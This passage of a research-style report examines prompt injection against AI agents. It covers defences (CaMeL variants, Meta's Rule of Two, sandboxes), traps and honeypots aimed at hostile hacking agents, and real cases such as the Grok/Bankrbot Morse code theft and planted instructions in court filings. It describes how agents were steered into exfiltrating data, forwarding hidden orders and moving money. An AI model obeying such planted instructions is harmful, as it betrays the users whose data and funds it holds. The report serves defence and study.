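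Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated an attack they call branch steering. A plan for browsing usually includes a step that closes any cookie notice. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one, so that the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site. The click was in the plan, so the attack doesn't violate control-flow integrity. Policies can't easily help, because they can judge an action like "send an email to this address", but "click at this point on the screen" could mean anything. As defences, the researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, but they also built attacks designed to defeat such checks.

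A different problem arises when one agent delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked the agents to summarise a list of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address as well. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the summary that the coordinator passed to the messaging agent included the planted text. The messaging agent treated the coordinator's message as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added an email to its plan.

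The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, has agents communicate through two channels. One carries trusted instructions, and the other carries anything derived from a tool's output, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. Averaged over five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent had crossed from one agent to another.

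The same paper suggests that the loss of usefulness shrinks as models improve. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Adding the second channel lowered the success rate of those two by less than one further point. A planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any, so it makes sense that models that are better at programming lose less.

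Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the program before any tool runs. It works out every path the program could take and tests each against rules, such as

Always(send money ⇒ neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data).

If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and tries again. The original CaMeL would detect the problem only on reaching the payment, after running all the earlier steps and perhaps leaving a job half done. CaMeLoT can also require something to happen eventually, such as closing an incident report, which CaMeL's checks on single actions can't express. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

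### Simpler rules with the same aim

Building an interpreter and writing a policy for every tool is a lot of work. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule that a developer can apply on paper. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
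- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Willison's lethal trifecta partly inspired the rule, but the rule also covers damage other than data theft, because C includes any change the agent can make.

Meta's example of an agent without B is a research assistant that browses anywhere and fills in forms, but runs in an isolated browser with none of the user's logins. An agent without A might write code inside a company while reading only material from approved authors. An agent can also change its properties during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently switching off outside communication before it opens internal files.

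The rule depends on the developer knowing what the agent can reach. Cline's triage agent had A and C, but its developers might have judged that it lacked B, because they overlooked the route through the shared cache to the publishing keys.

OpenAI applies a similar idea in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for enterprise customers in February, and OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June. It limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the web or outside services, including live web access. According to the help page that Willison (2026) quotes, it is meant to block the last stage of data theft by limiting outgoing requests. Injections can still reach the model, for instance in an uploaded file or a stored copy of a web page, and make its answers wrong. An attack like Ayush Paul's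 on Claude would fail under such a restriction, because his server learned the user's name from live page requests.

Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can reach only certain files and internet addresses. This limits the damage from hostile code, including code the agent was tricked into installing, but doesn't prevent misuse of whatever the sandbox allows. Tallam and Miller give the example of an attacker using an agent that is allowed to send email to send out private data. EchoLeak also got past a list of approved addresses by sending its request through a Microsoft service on the list. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential, such as a password or key, lets an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions it is authorised to take there. CaMeL's policies are more precise than a sandbox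 because they can allow an email to one person and block the same email to another.

### Do useful agents need the forbidden combinations?

The main objection to all these designs is that people want agents that read messages from strangers, know the user's affairs and act on both. Meta introduces its rule with an email assistant that needs all three properties. To comply, the assistant must ignore most senders, work without the real mailbox, or ask before writing to anyone new. Meta admits that the rule will be hard to apply to some of the most wanted uses, such as background agents with nobody available to approve their actions.

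CaMeL has trouble with any request whose steps are in the untrusted material, such as "do what this email asks", because the planner can't write a program for instructions it isn't allowed to read. Garby and colleagues observed two runs without policies in which the planner was asked to follow the instructions in a file. Both times it wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, which handed control back to the attacker. The developers of TypeGuard, a related system that Garby and colleagues discuss, found that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

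Designers of these systems mostly accept the loss. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers from companies and universities who deliberately keep agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" and consider this a valuable trade-off. For tasks that need more freedom, CaMeL and the Rule of Two both ask the user. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to maintain policies and may tire of approving requests. That is a serious weakness, given how few developers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command. Tallam and Miller would ask users fewer questions by letting low-risk actions through and keeping the strictest checks for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders.

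Garby and colleagues offer a more promising answer. Before their planner sees any untrusted data, it can mark where a task needs to rely on that data, such as for the amount on a bill. Using Qwen3.7-plus, their agent solved 36 of 48 banking runs with this option and 30 without it. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of the 1,296 runs that included one, both in the case of the false bill. The planner decides when to make these exceptions, so a careless one could make too many.

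The objection is weaker for agents with one narrow job, such as Cline's triage agent, which didn't need a command line to sort and answer issues.

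## Traps that defenders set for hostile agents

An AI agent that breaks into a computer also has to read text written by strangers. It opens files, logs and settings where the computer's owner can plant text, much as some website owners do to deter crawlers. Researchers have used such text to detect hostile agents, mislead them and make them stop.

### Counting AI attackers with a honeypot

A honeypot is a decoy system that attracts attackers so that defenders can detect or study them. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous uses of AI, first described one for AI agents in October 2024. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) tried to tell agents apart from the scripts and people that also attack servers. They put deliberately vulnerable servers on ten internet addresses, gave some of them names that suggested government defence work, and listed them on search engines that hackers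 use. They planted instructions in the login greeting, the output of common commands, and some files.

An ordinary attack script runs fixed commands and can't follow a new instruction written in English. A person can, but needs several seconds to read it and type a reply. The researchers' test agents, which ran on GPT-4o, usually replied within 1.7 seconds. A visitor that obeyed a planted instruction within that time was therefore probably an AI agent. Speed alone would not have distinguished agents from scripts, because the scripts were even faster, at 0.67 seconds on average.

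In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and eight of the attackers might have been AI agents. One of them obeyed an instruction and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds to respond, and Reworr and Volkov suspect that it was a person who happened to comply. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project from around the same time, lists only one confirmed agent that passed both tests.

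The website for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* later reported 16,629,593 attempts, 14 possible agents and three confirmed ones. The second half of that traffic added only six possible agents, so there is no sign of growth.

These counts are a poor guide to how many attackers use AI now. The servers offered only remote login to anyone who came across them, while serious attackers choose their targets. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper by the security company Horizon3.ai, cites an espionage campaign disclosed by Anthropic in which an AI agent did 80 to 90% of the work. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a Microsoft report from October 2026 on a state campaign that used an AI hacking system called ARTEX. Palisade's servers would probably have recorded neither campaign. Palisade would also miss an agent that ignored the planted instructions, and would mistake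 an agent for a person if it reasoned for ten seconds before each command.

### Misleading an agent without giving it orders

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), a USENIX Security paper, describes 15 techniques for use against hacking agents and groups them under six strategies.

| Strategy | What the defender plants | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mislead perception | A false record that all known flaws have been repaired, or characters that hide text from a model but not from a person | The agent gives up or misses something important |
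| Divert attention | Wrong version numbers, or a trail of hints that leads to other machines | The agent wastes time |
| Specialised lures | Bait that a skilled human would find too obvious, or passwords that models and people copy differently | The defender learns that the intruder is an AI |
| Model corruption | Long lists of imaginary flaws, or files that refer to one another in a circle | The agent loses track or goes round in a loop |
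| Role manipulation | Text that triggers a refusal, or new instructions | The agent stops or changes its goal |
| Forced code execution | A program that looks useful for the attack | The agent sets off an alarm, wastes computing time or runs the defender's code on the attacker's computer |

Only one of the 15 techniques, giving the agent a new role or goal, requires prompt injection. Eleven depend at least partly on false information. An agent exploring an unfamiliar network has to act on what it finds there, so a wrong version number can lead it to target the wrong flaw without any injected command. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues reworded the traps as injections, most worked less well, often because the model noticed the manipulation.

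Some traps exploit the way agents search. In one experiment, researchers gave an agent access to a file server where a folder with a promising name contained 250 more folders, each inside the last. In 20 trials, the agent consistently went all the way to the bottom.

Across four models, the techniques succeeded in 55 to 68% of tests on average. False information counted as a success if it entered the agent's notes, even if it didn't stop the attack. The tests on 11 practice machines built for hacking contests are more informative. PentestGPT, an agent running on GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times without traps and three times with ten traps. It found a way in during 19 of the 33 runs without traps and none of the 33 runs with them.

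The paper describes this as a 100% success rate on 11 machines. But on three of those machines the agent never got in even without traps, so they provide no evidence about whether the defence works. The difference on the other eight is still large, but it comes from one agent and a model that is now several generations old.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the traps. Warning the agent in its instructions cut the traps' success rate from 84% to 1%, but the agent then also rejected 94% of harmless material, which would make it nearly useless for hacking. A vote among several detectors did better. It let 14.2% of traps succeed and rejected 25% of harmless material. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance that at least one of ten such traps works is

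1 − (1 − 0.142)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 78%.

Repetition helps the defender here, because the agent has to get past every trap it meets.

More recent attackers seem more selective. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) found that AI attackers identified 97% of honeypots when briefed on the known signs, compared with 19% without the briefing. Those were standard honeypots with documented flaws, which are probably easier to recognise than a false note written for one network. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can also use its suspicions to decide which machines are worth its limited budget.

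Running code on the attacker's computer is the riskiest of these techniques, because the computer may not belong to a criminal. The Mythos 5 agent that attacked real developers in July 2026 was part of a test run by a British government institute.

### Text that makes an attacking model refuse

Tracebit, a company that sells decoy credentials and other digital tripwires, looked for a way to make a decoy stop an attack as well as reveal it. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in an earlier test, the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the decoys gave defenders only about eight minutes' warning.

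Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (July 2026) describes decoy secrets that contain a short text on a subject AI developers train their models to avoid. When an attacking agent reads the text, the model may refuse to continue, or the company that runs the model may cut it off. The defender also gets an alert that somebody has opened the decoy. Text about dangerous biology worked best against Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and text about Chinese political taboos worked best against GLM 5.2, DeepSeek 4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

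Tracebit tested these five models in an Amazon Web Services cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack routes. Each agent started with a low-level login and instructions to act as an authorised tester, explore everything and do as much as it could without destroying anything.

| What the agent achieved | Runs without a decoy | Runs with the text in a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one attack route | 91% | 15% |
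| Gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Gained administrator access and left itself a way back in | 36% | 1% |

The fall from 57% to 5% therefore refers to administrator access, not "full compromise", a term Tracebit uses only for the last row of the table. Opus 4.8 went from 93% administrator access to none. But the study had only 152 runs, or about 15 per model and condition if Tracebit divided them evenly. No successes in 15 independent runs would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 18%.

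The agents had no warning that such texts existed, and Tracebit had picked the texts by trying many candidates and keeping those that worked. This setup resembles the early tests of injection defences, whose results looked excellent until attackers adapted. Tracebit had not tested any OpenAI model, and Anthropic's safeguards prevented it from testing Claude Fable 5.

Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, objects that the method works only on models with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run models without them. Tracebit says it hasn't tested such models. The objection may also apply to ordinary Chinese models. Tracebit's texts stopped these models when Tracebit used them through Chinese providers, and its illustration shows DeepSeek's service ending the run with an error message. But an attacker who downloads the model and runs it privately avoids the provider's filter.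 For now, some attackers still use models with guardrails. Tracebit cites a June report by Anthropic that criminals were using Claude through Claude Code.

A commenter on Schneier's post raises a different objection: attackers will see in their logs where the agent stopped and filter out such text. Filtering seems likely to work. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' filters rejected too much harmless material, but they had to detect plausible lies about a network. A passage about biological weapons among a company's passwords should be much easier to spot. Tracebit has also published its texts, so an attacker can practise on them. It found that the texts were still about 90% effective after a simple encoding. The encoding would defeat a filter that looked only for exact words, but a filter could decode the text first. Neither Tracebit nor Schneier reports a test against an attacker who filters.

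Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) partly answers both objections. It extends the term "context bomb" to traps that waste an agent's time or mislead it, and excludes runs that ended in a refusal from the results. In 773 runs, seven models faced nine such traps, separately or together. Agents reached at least one of their objectives in 70 of 71 runs without traps and in 13 of 70 runs with all nine.

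One trap was a forged security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. Four of the models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, and in 2 of 40 when it was the only trap. They avoided the real targets because they treated them as decoys, so teaching an agent to avoid traps can also help the defender.

GPT-6 Astra was harder to stop, and reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs against all nine traps. However, it took 81 minutes on average instead of 9, and completed fewer than half as many objectives. Tracebit says more capable models were generally harder to deceive, and it expects its research to end up in their training data.

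### Decoys among an agent's own tools

Decoys can also reveal that an attacker has taken control of the defender's own agent. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds three fake tools to the agent's real ones, including one that appears to export all user data. No legitimate request should need them, so a call to one suggests that the agent is following somebody else's instructions. The hotel agent, for example, would not need to export all of the traveller's data to compare three prices.

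AgentShield also plants fake passwords and keys, and raises an alarm if one appears in a tool call. A third check compares the details of each call with a list of approved values, such as known bank accounts and email domains. All three checks happen before the tool runs. They don't examine the text the agent read, so an attacker can't avoid them just by rewording or translating an injection.

Rassul and Rashid ran 512 attacks on each of four models in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. AgentShield raised an alarm in 26 to 37% of attempts. Rassul and Rashid consider this adequate because the agents ignored most of the injections, which left nothing to detect. AgentShield caught 117 of the 129 attacks they count as successful on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini.

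Those counts are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which gives attack success rates without a defence of 10% for GPT-4o-mini and 0% for GPT-5-mini. The larger counts may include runs in which the agent started to follow an injection but did no harm. If every run in which the agent touched a trap was counted, the high detection rates are partly true by definition.

The fake tools also raised fewer of the alarms than the paper's emphasis on deception suggests. They raised 15 on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 120 from the list of approved values, and none on Llama 3.3. The fake passwords never raised an alarm in the standard tests, because the agents in those tests didn't browse files where they could have found them.

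AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs, all on GPT-4o-mini. The upper bound on the true rate is 0.8%, or about 3% if the five repeats of each of the 97 tasks always ended the same way. A real office would probably have more false alarms, because people write to new contacts and pay new suppliers, and the list of approved values would flag both.

The researchers also wrote 48 attacks meant to evade the traps, some with full knowledge of the design. None evaded detection on the two OpenAI models, but 5 of 17 successful attacks did on Llama 3.3, as did 2 of 24 on DeepSeek-V3. Warning the agents that a particular tool was a trap didn't reliably keep them away from it. However, the researchers wrote these attacks by hand in advance and didn't use a program to revise them after each failure. AgentShield also can't detect an attack that uses only normal tools and approved recipients,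 so Håkon Måløy's Word document, which made Copilot halve the figures in a report, probably wouldn't have raised an alarm.

### Would more resistant models ignore these traps?

Better resistance to injection would weaken traps that rely on the attacker's agent following injected instructions. Palisade's honeypot detects agents by whether they follow such instructions, so an agent running on Claude Opus 5, which rarely followed injections in Anthropic's tests, might well go undetected. AgentShield would also raise fewer alarms, but only because attackers would take control of fewer agents.

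Tracebit's original texts would probably become less effective too. Malware authors had already used the same trick to stop AI tools from inspecting their programs, so AI companies have a good reason to fix the weakness for their honest customers. Ye and colleagues found that models don't reliably treat everything in a file as information. A model that did could read an alarming passage and carry on with its task. A provider's filter might still end the run, since it may react to the subject regardless of where the text came from.

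False information should stay effective for longer than planted commands, because it gives a model no command to resist. *Hacking the Hackers* reports an experiment by Prinos, Brush and Denton in which 21 models examined 174 descriptions of files and web traffic and chose what to attack. The models fell for traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human security testers in an earlier study. When a model's reasoning identified a trap, the model still attacked it 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned possible traps in 98% of cases and still fell for them in 73%. Two open-weight models specialised for security work fell for them in 72% and 63% of cases, so an attacker who avoids commercial models may still set off alarms.

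However, the models were only marking lines in a text, and they faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. An agent that loses its access as soon as it touches a decoy might learn to be more careful. The bait also didn't significantly distract the models from the real weaknesses, which they found more often than the humans did.

Decoys may therefore remain useful as alarms after they stop diverting the best agents. They can also slow an agent that knows about them, because it has to consider whether each password it finds is real. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) quotes an OpenAI talk that recommended decoys for this reason after the company's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

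## Why harmful attacks have stayed rare

Researchers have found planted instructions on about 8 in every million public web pages. Confirmed losses are much harder to find. Writing in December, Willison (2025) asked in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* whether anyone would care about prompt injection as long as no headline-grabbing case had caused real economic harm. In May 2026, somebody used an injection to take about $200,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet tied to an AI chatbot.

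### What people have lost so far

Bankr is a trading service whose customers buy, sell and send cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences to its bot, Bankrbot, on the social network X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot. One of those accounts belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers people in public posts.

The attacker asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass the result to Bankrbot. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message*, the decoded message was an order to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens. Grok posted it, and Bankrbot treated the post as an instruction from the wallet's owner. The attacker sold the tokens and deleted the account.

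Grok only translated and forwarded a message, as a user had asked. The more serious fault was in Bankrbot, which treated any text posted under the right name as permission to move money. Attack of the Fanboy places the attack somewhere between direct and indirect injection, which seems right because the attacker wrote to Grok directly but reached Bankrbot only through Grok's reply.

A Bankr developer said that the attacker had returned 80% of the money and that DRB holders would discuss whether to let the attacker keep the rest as an informal reward, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*.

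A second theft followed two weeks later. On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 wallets, and promised to repay the owners. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) puts the loss at at least $170,000, while Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000.

This was much less clearly an injection. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, blamed the same trust between Grok and Bankrbot, but his post cites a reply from Bankr's own bot account as the source. Bankr told victims to create new wallets with new recovery phrases on a clean device and to check their computers for malware, which makes more sense if someone had stolen the wallets' keys. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account, which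 also points towards stolen keys.

A larger loss in June is even harder to classify. Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026) describes a man who asked ChatGPT where to exchange one token for another. He followed a link in ChatGPT's answer, which led to a phishing site, where he approved unlimited withdrawals and lost about $2.1 million. The fake DeBank site in Zscaler's report contained hidden text meant to produce this kind of recommendation. But nobody has shown that planted text put the link into ChatGPT's answer, and the victim approved the withdrawals himself.

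Prompt injection has now cost someone serious money, but the Grok theft seems to be the only large loss we can attribute to it with much confidence. It was small by the standards of cryptocurrency crime. Bitcoinist lists two thefts from April 2026, of $280 million from Drift Protocol and $292 million from Kelp. The Kelp theft was nearly 1,500 times the size of the Grok theft.

### How much a planted page can earn

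Computer security researchers have long puzzled over why attackers do so much less than they could. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asked why most internet users come to no harm in a given year even though so many of them have weak security. They answered that someone who attacks people in large numbers needs a method that is profitable on average, not just one that works on some victims. A weakness can therefore be easy to demonstrate without being worth exploiting. For example, an attacker who knows the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get into that customer's bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost more than the accounts are worth.

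The same reasoning applies to a page that tries to make visiting agents pay. The attacker's expected profit is

profit = *V* × *c* × *a* × *m* − *K*,

where *V* is the number of agent visits, *c* the share of agents that comply, *a* the share of those that are able to pay, *m* the amount each one pays, and *K* the attacker's costs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 agents visit an attacker's page, 1% obey it, 2% of those can pay, and each payment is $100. The attacker receives two payments, which total $200 before costs, or two cents per visit. If the attacker has to spend more than that per visit on advertising to attract agents, the scheme loses money.

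The fake Python library's site asked for $3 a payment, so the same traffic would bring in $6 there. A scammer who charges so little needs many visits, which may be why the same person built so many sites. SC Media reports that other sites asked agents for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses.

Growing adoption of agents affects several of these numbers at once:

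| Change | Visits | Share that comply | Share able to pay | Payment | Takings before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1% | 2% | $100 | $200 |
| Five times as many visits | 50,000 | 1% | 2% | $100 | $1,000 |
| Ten times as many agents able to pay | 10,000 | 1% | 20% | $100 | $2,000 |
| Both | 50,000 | 1% | 20% | $100 | $10,000 |
| Both, with models ten times as resistant | 50,000 | 0.1% | 20% | $100 | $1,000 |

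Doubling any one factor doubles the attacker's takings, so a factor's importance depends on how much it can change. The share of agents able to pay probably has the most room to grow at first, because it starts low and could jump as soon as one large company gives its agents a payment method. In the last row, the attacker earns five times as much as at the start, even though models have become ten times harder to fool.

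The formula leaves out some things that would help defenders. Companies may give payment rights mainly to the models that best resist injection. Spending limits cap the payment, and a bank can reverse a card payment after a complaint.

It also covers only attacks on whichever agents happen to visit. The person who robbed Grok's wallet needed only one target, and blockchain records are public, so anyone could look up what the wallet held. A low average across all agents offers little protection to an agent that holds $200,000 and has permission to send it.

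### Criminals have easier ways to make money

According to Google, the injections it found were unsophisticated partly because attackers used to consider injection exotic and difficult, and because the systems they took over often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Proofpoint, a security company that monitors criminal forums, suggests in *Notes from Underground* that criminals have little incentive to change their methods because deceiving people still works very well, though it calls this speculation.

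If it is right, we would expect criminals to use AI mostly for crimes they already know, and they seem to. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that they use it mainly to speed up routine work such as drafting phishing messages. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* (2026) describes a study of 163 discussion threads from the first seven months of 2025. The four main themes were using ordinary chatbots for crime, selling criminal chatbots, adapting models to particular operations, and the risks of getting caught; attacking other people's agents was not among them.

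Even criminals who use agents often attack conventional targets. In Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*, the security company Straiker describes attackers who used AI agents to collect passwords and customer data from financial organisations in Latin America. When the models refused a request, the attackers reportedly switched to attack code they had written in advance. Nobody has independently verified the findings for all the alleged targets.

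Attackers also tend to avoid needlessly difficult methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about attacks on machine-learning systems in general. Researchers often use gradients to find the input most likely to fool a model. Apruzzese and colleagues, from industry and universities, could not identify a real attacker who had done this, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), they also argued that the most practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

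The record on agents looks similar so far. The person who attacked Cline copied Khan's published wording, and had tried an older trick with a branch name on another company the day before. The FakeGit campaign used fake downloads to get people looking for software to install malware, and did not need a model to obey hidden instructions. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that its operators set up about 7,600 fraudulent repositories on GitHub and disguised more than 800 of them as skills or other add-ons for agents.

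The explanation that attacks are rare because they earn criminals little fits the evidence better than any other single explanation, but it is hard to test because it is consistent with almost any low number of attacks. Looking at where attacks appear first would be a better test. If criminals are waiting for better returns, they should start with agents that have close access to money that is hard to recover once stolen, and cryptocurrency agents are the clearest example.

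### Agents often failed to finish the attack

In the *WASP* and *ANGLER* benchmarks, many agents started to follow an injection but few completed the attacker's goal. This is the pattern we would expect if their own incompetence protected agents, so it has probably spoiled some real attacks as well, especially those that needed a long series of clicks.

But an attacker can choose a goal that requires very little skill from the agent. Claude installed Khan's test package in every attempt, and Bankrbot had to make only one transfer. Neither action was harder than the agent's normal work. Agents' incompetence may explain why elaborate attacks failed, but it doesn't explain why so few people tried simple ones.

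It should also become less important as agents improve. For this reason, Google expects more capable systems to become more valuable targets. It also expects attackers to cut their costs by automating their work with agents.

### Few agents could spend money unsupervised

Most early agents could summarise a page but not buy anything. Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, calls a browser assistant that only summarises "low-risk" and one that can send emails, run commands or process payments a high-impact target. If he is right, losses should be concentrated among agents that can make payments without human approval. The Grok theft fits this pattern closely. Bankrbot had direct access to the wallet, and a membership token had given that wallet extra transfer rights. Attack of the Fanboy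 reports that the attacker had sent Grok the token to unlock those rights, but The Insider reports that the attacker found it already in the wallet.

A few models paid the fake licence fee when Zscaler gave them a payment tool with no spending limit, but the company found no agent that had paid it outside the test.

However, agents' limited powers are a poor explanation for the lack of data theft. Thousands of companies had given Copilot access to their emails and files, and many coding agents could reach passwords and keys. Flaws were also common. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a report every day on AI tools that were vulnerable to prompt injection. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules among the tools he had covered by the middle of the month.

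Attackers therefore could reach valuable data well before they could reach many agents that could make payments. The obstacle was probably turning the data into money. A stolen file is valuable only to someone who can sell it or use it for extortion, and criminals who can do that already have other ways to steal files.

### Defences have stopped some attacks

If defences explain the low number of losses, many attempts should be failing, and losses should follow when somebody removes a defence. Bankr is an unusually clear example of a loss after a defence was removed. An earlier version of its bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent injection through another language model. The developers left this rule out of the latest version, according to The Insider, and the theft followed. Bankr then restored the rule, which was a simple restriction on whose posts could move money and didn't depend on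 the model recognising an attack.

Courts have also caught people who planted instructions. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, describes lawyers in Brazil whose petition included a command for an AI system to contest it only superficially. The court's software detected and blocked the command. In Connecticut, a man representing himself lost the right to file electronically after he hid white text in his filings that told any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court said it didn't use AI to review filings, so software may have had nothing to do with protecting it. We know about these two attempts only because they failed. A hidden sentence that made the other side's AI summary slightly more favourable might never have been discovered.

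The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, says harmful attacks have stayed rare in large part because of defences. Its August 2026 list ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk in applications built on language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone. OWASP says security teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

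Defences may be stopping many attacks inside companies with good security teams, but outsiders can't check this without records of the blocked attempts. Searches of the public web give the explanation little support. Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 injections meant to extract secrets, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. If defences were blocking many attempts at theft, we would expect these searches to find more of the injections, although they would miss any sent by email. Strong defences could also discourage people from trying by reducing the expected profit, but then it would be hard to separate strong defences from low profit as explanations.

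### Some attacks may have gone unnoticed

Victims may also fail to notice an attack, or notice and keep quiet. If so, discoveries should depend heavily on luck, as a case from early December 2026 illustrates. A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro was using an AI agent with the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider. After about an hour, some ordinary queries began returning errors with a long English text addressed to the agent.

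The details requested in the text were the user's login name, email address and internet address, the location of the project's code, the name of the AI model, and the agent's task and instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text appeared only when a request included the tool's exact identifying string. Slight changes to the string produced ordinary errors, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

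Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It said a high rate of requests had triggered the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and that it would stop returning such information as prompts. ZengLeiPro supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. The company hasn't said whether it received any data. An agent that complied would have sent the details to an address named in the response, and its user might have noticed only that the query took longer than usual.

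The Cline attack also left little evidence, and Bargury could reconstruct it only because a public archive had kept the deleted issue. People whose data is stolen this way still have their own copy, so nothing is missing. The Grok theft happened in public posts and on a public blockchain, so anyone could read the order and see the payment. It may be the best-documented loss partly because it would have been hard to hide.

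Many data thefts and $3 payments could go unnoticed because of poor visibility, but a series of large financial losses is much less likely to. Somebody would eventually notice the missing money, even if they never learned that an agent had sent it by following instructions on a web page.

### Injection tools on criminal forums

New evidence that criminals were becoming interested in prompt injection emerged on 30 July 2026, when Tarre (2026) reported in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that criminals were selling tools for indirect injection by subscription. Proofpoint had found the tools on closed forums, at prices starting at about $150 a month. They generate bait in the form of emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages.

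The emails contain white text on a white background, like the paragraph on the hotel page. One PDF looks like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contains an instruction to send out all the user's spreadsheets. It passed the virus scanners on VirusTotal because it contains no malicious code. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would even read the instruction where the seller had put it, and takes the file as a sign that criminals are still testing.

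The calendar invitations seem more dangerous. Some calendar programs add an invitation before the user has accepted it, and an assistant will read the text planted in the meeting's description when the user asks for a summary of the day. In Proofpoint's example, the planted instructions are to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions themselves. Criminals have used calendar invitations for years to send people links to fake login pages, but those attacks only worked if the person clicked the link.

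A fourth method hides instructions in advertisements, for instance in an image's text description. The attacker could then reach agents on reputable sites without breaking into those sites.

In the profit model's starting example, a $150 subscription would take three quarters of the $200 the page brings in. The subscription makes more sense for email, because the attacker can choose the recipients instead of waiting for visits. One stolen password from the right company could pay for years of the subscription.

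Proofpoint shows what the tools produce but does not identify any victims, and says it has yet to see the white-text method used regularly or on a large scale. The company sells protection against email attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. Benoît Dupont, a criminologist who worked on the study of forum discussions from 2025, considers advertisements for criminal AI products a useful early indicator, but cautions in Help Net Security that "advertising does not mean adoption".

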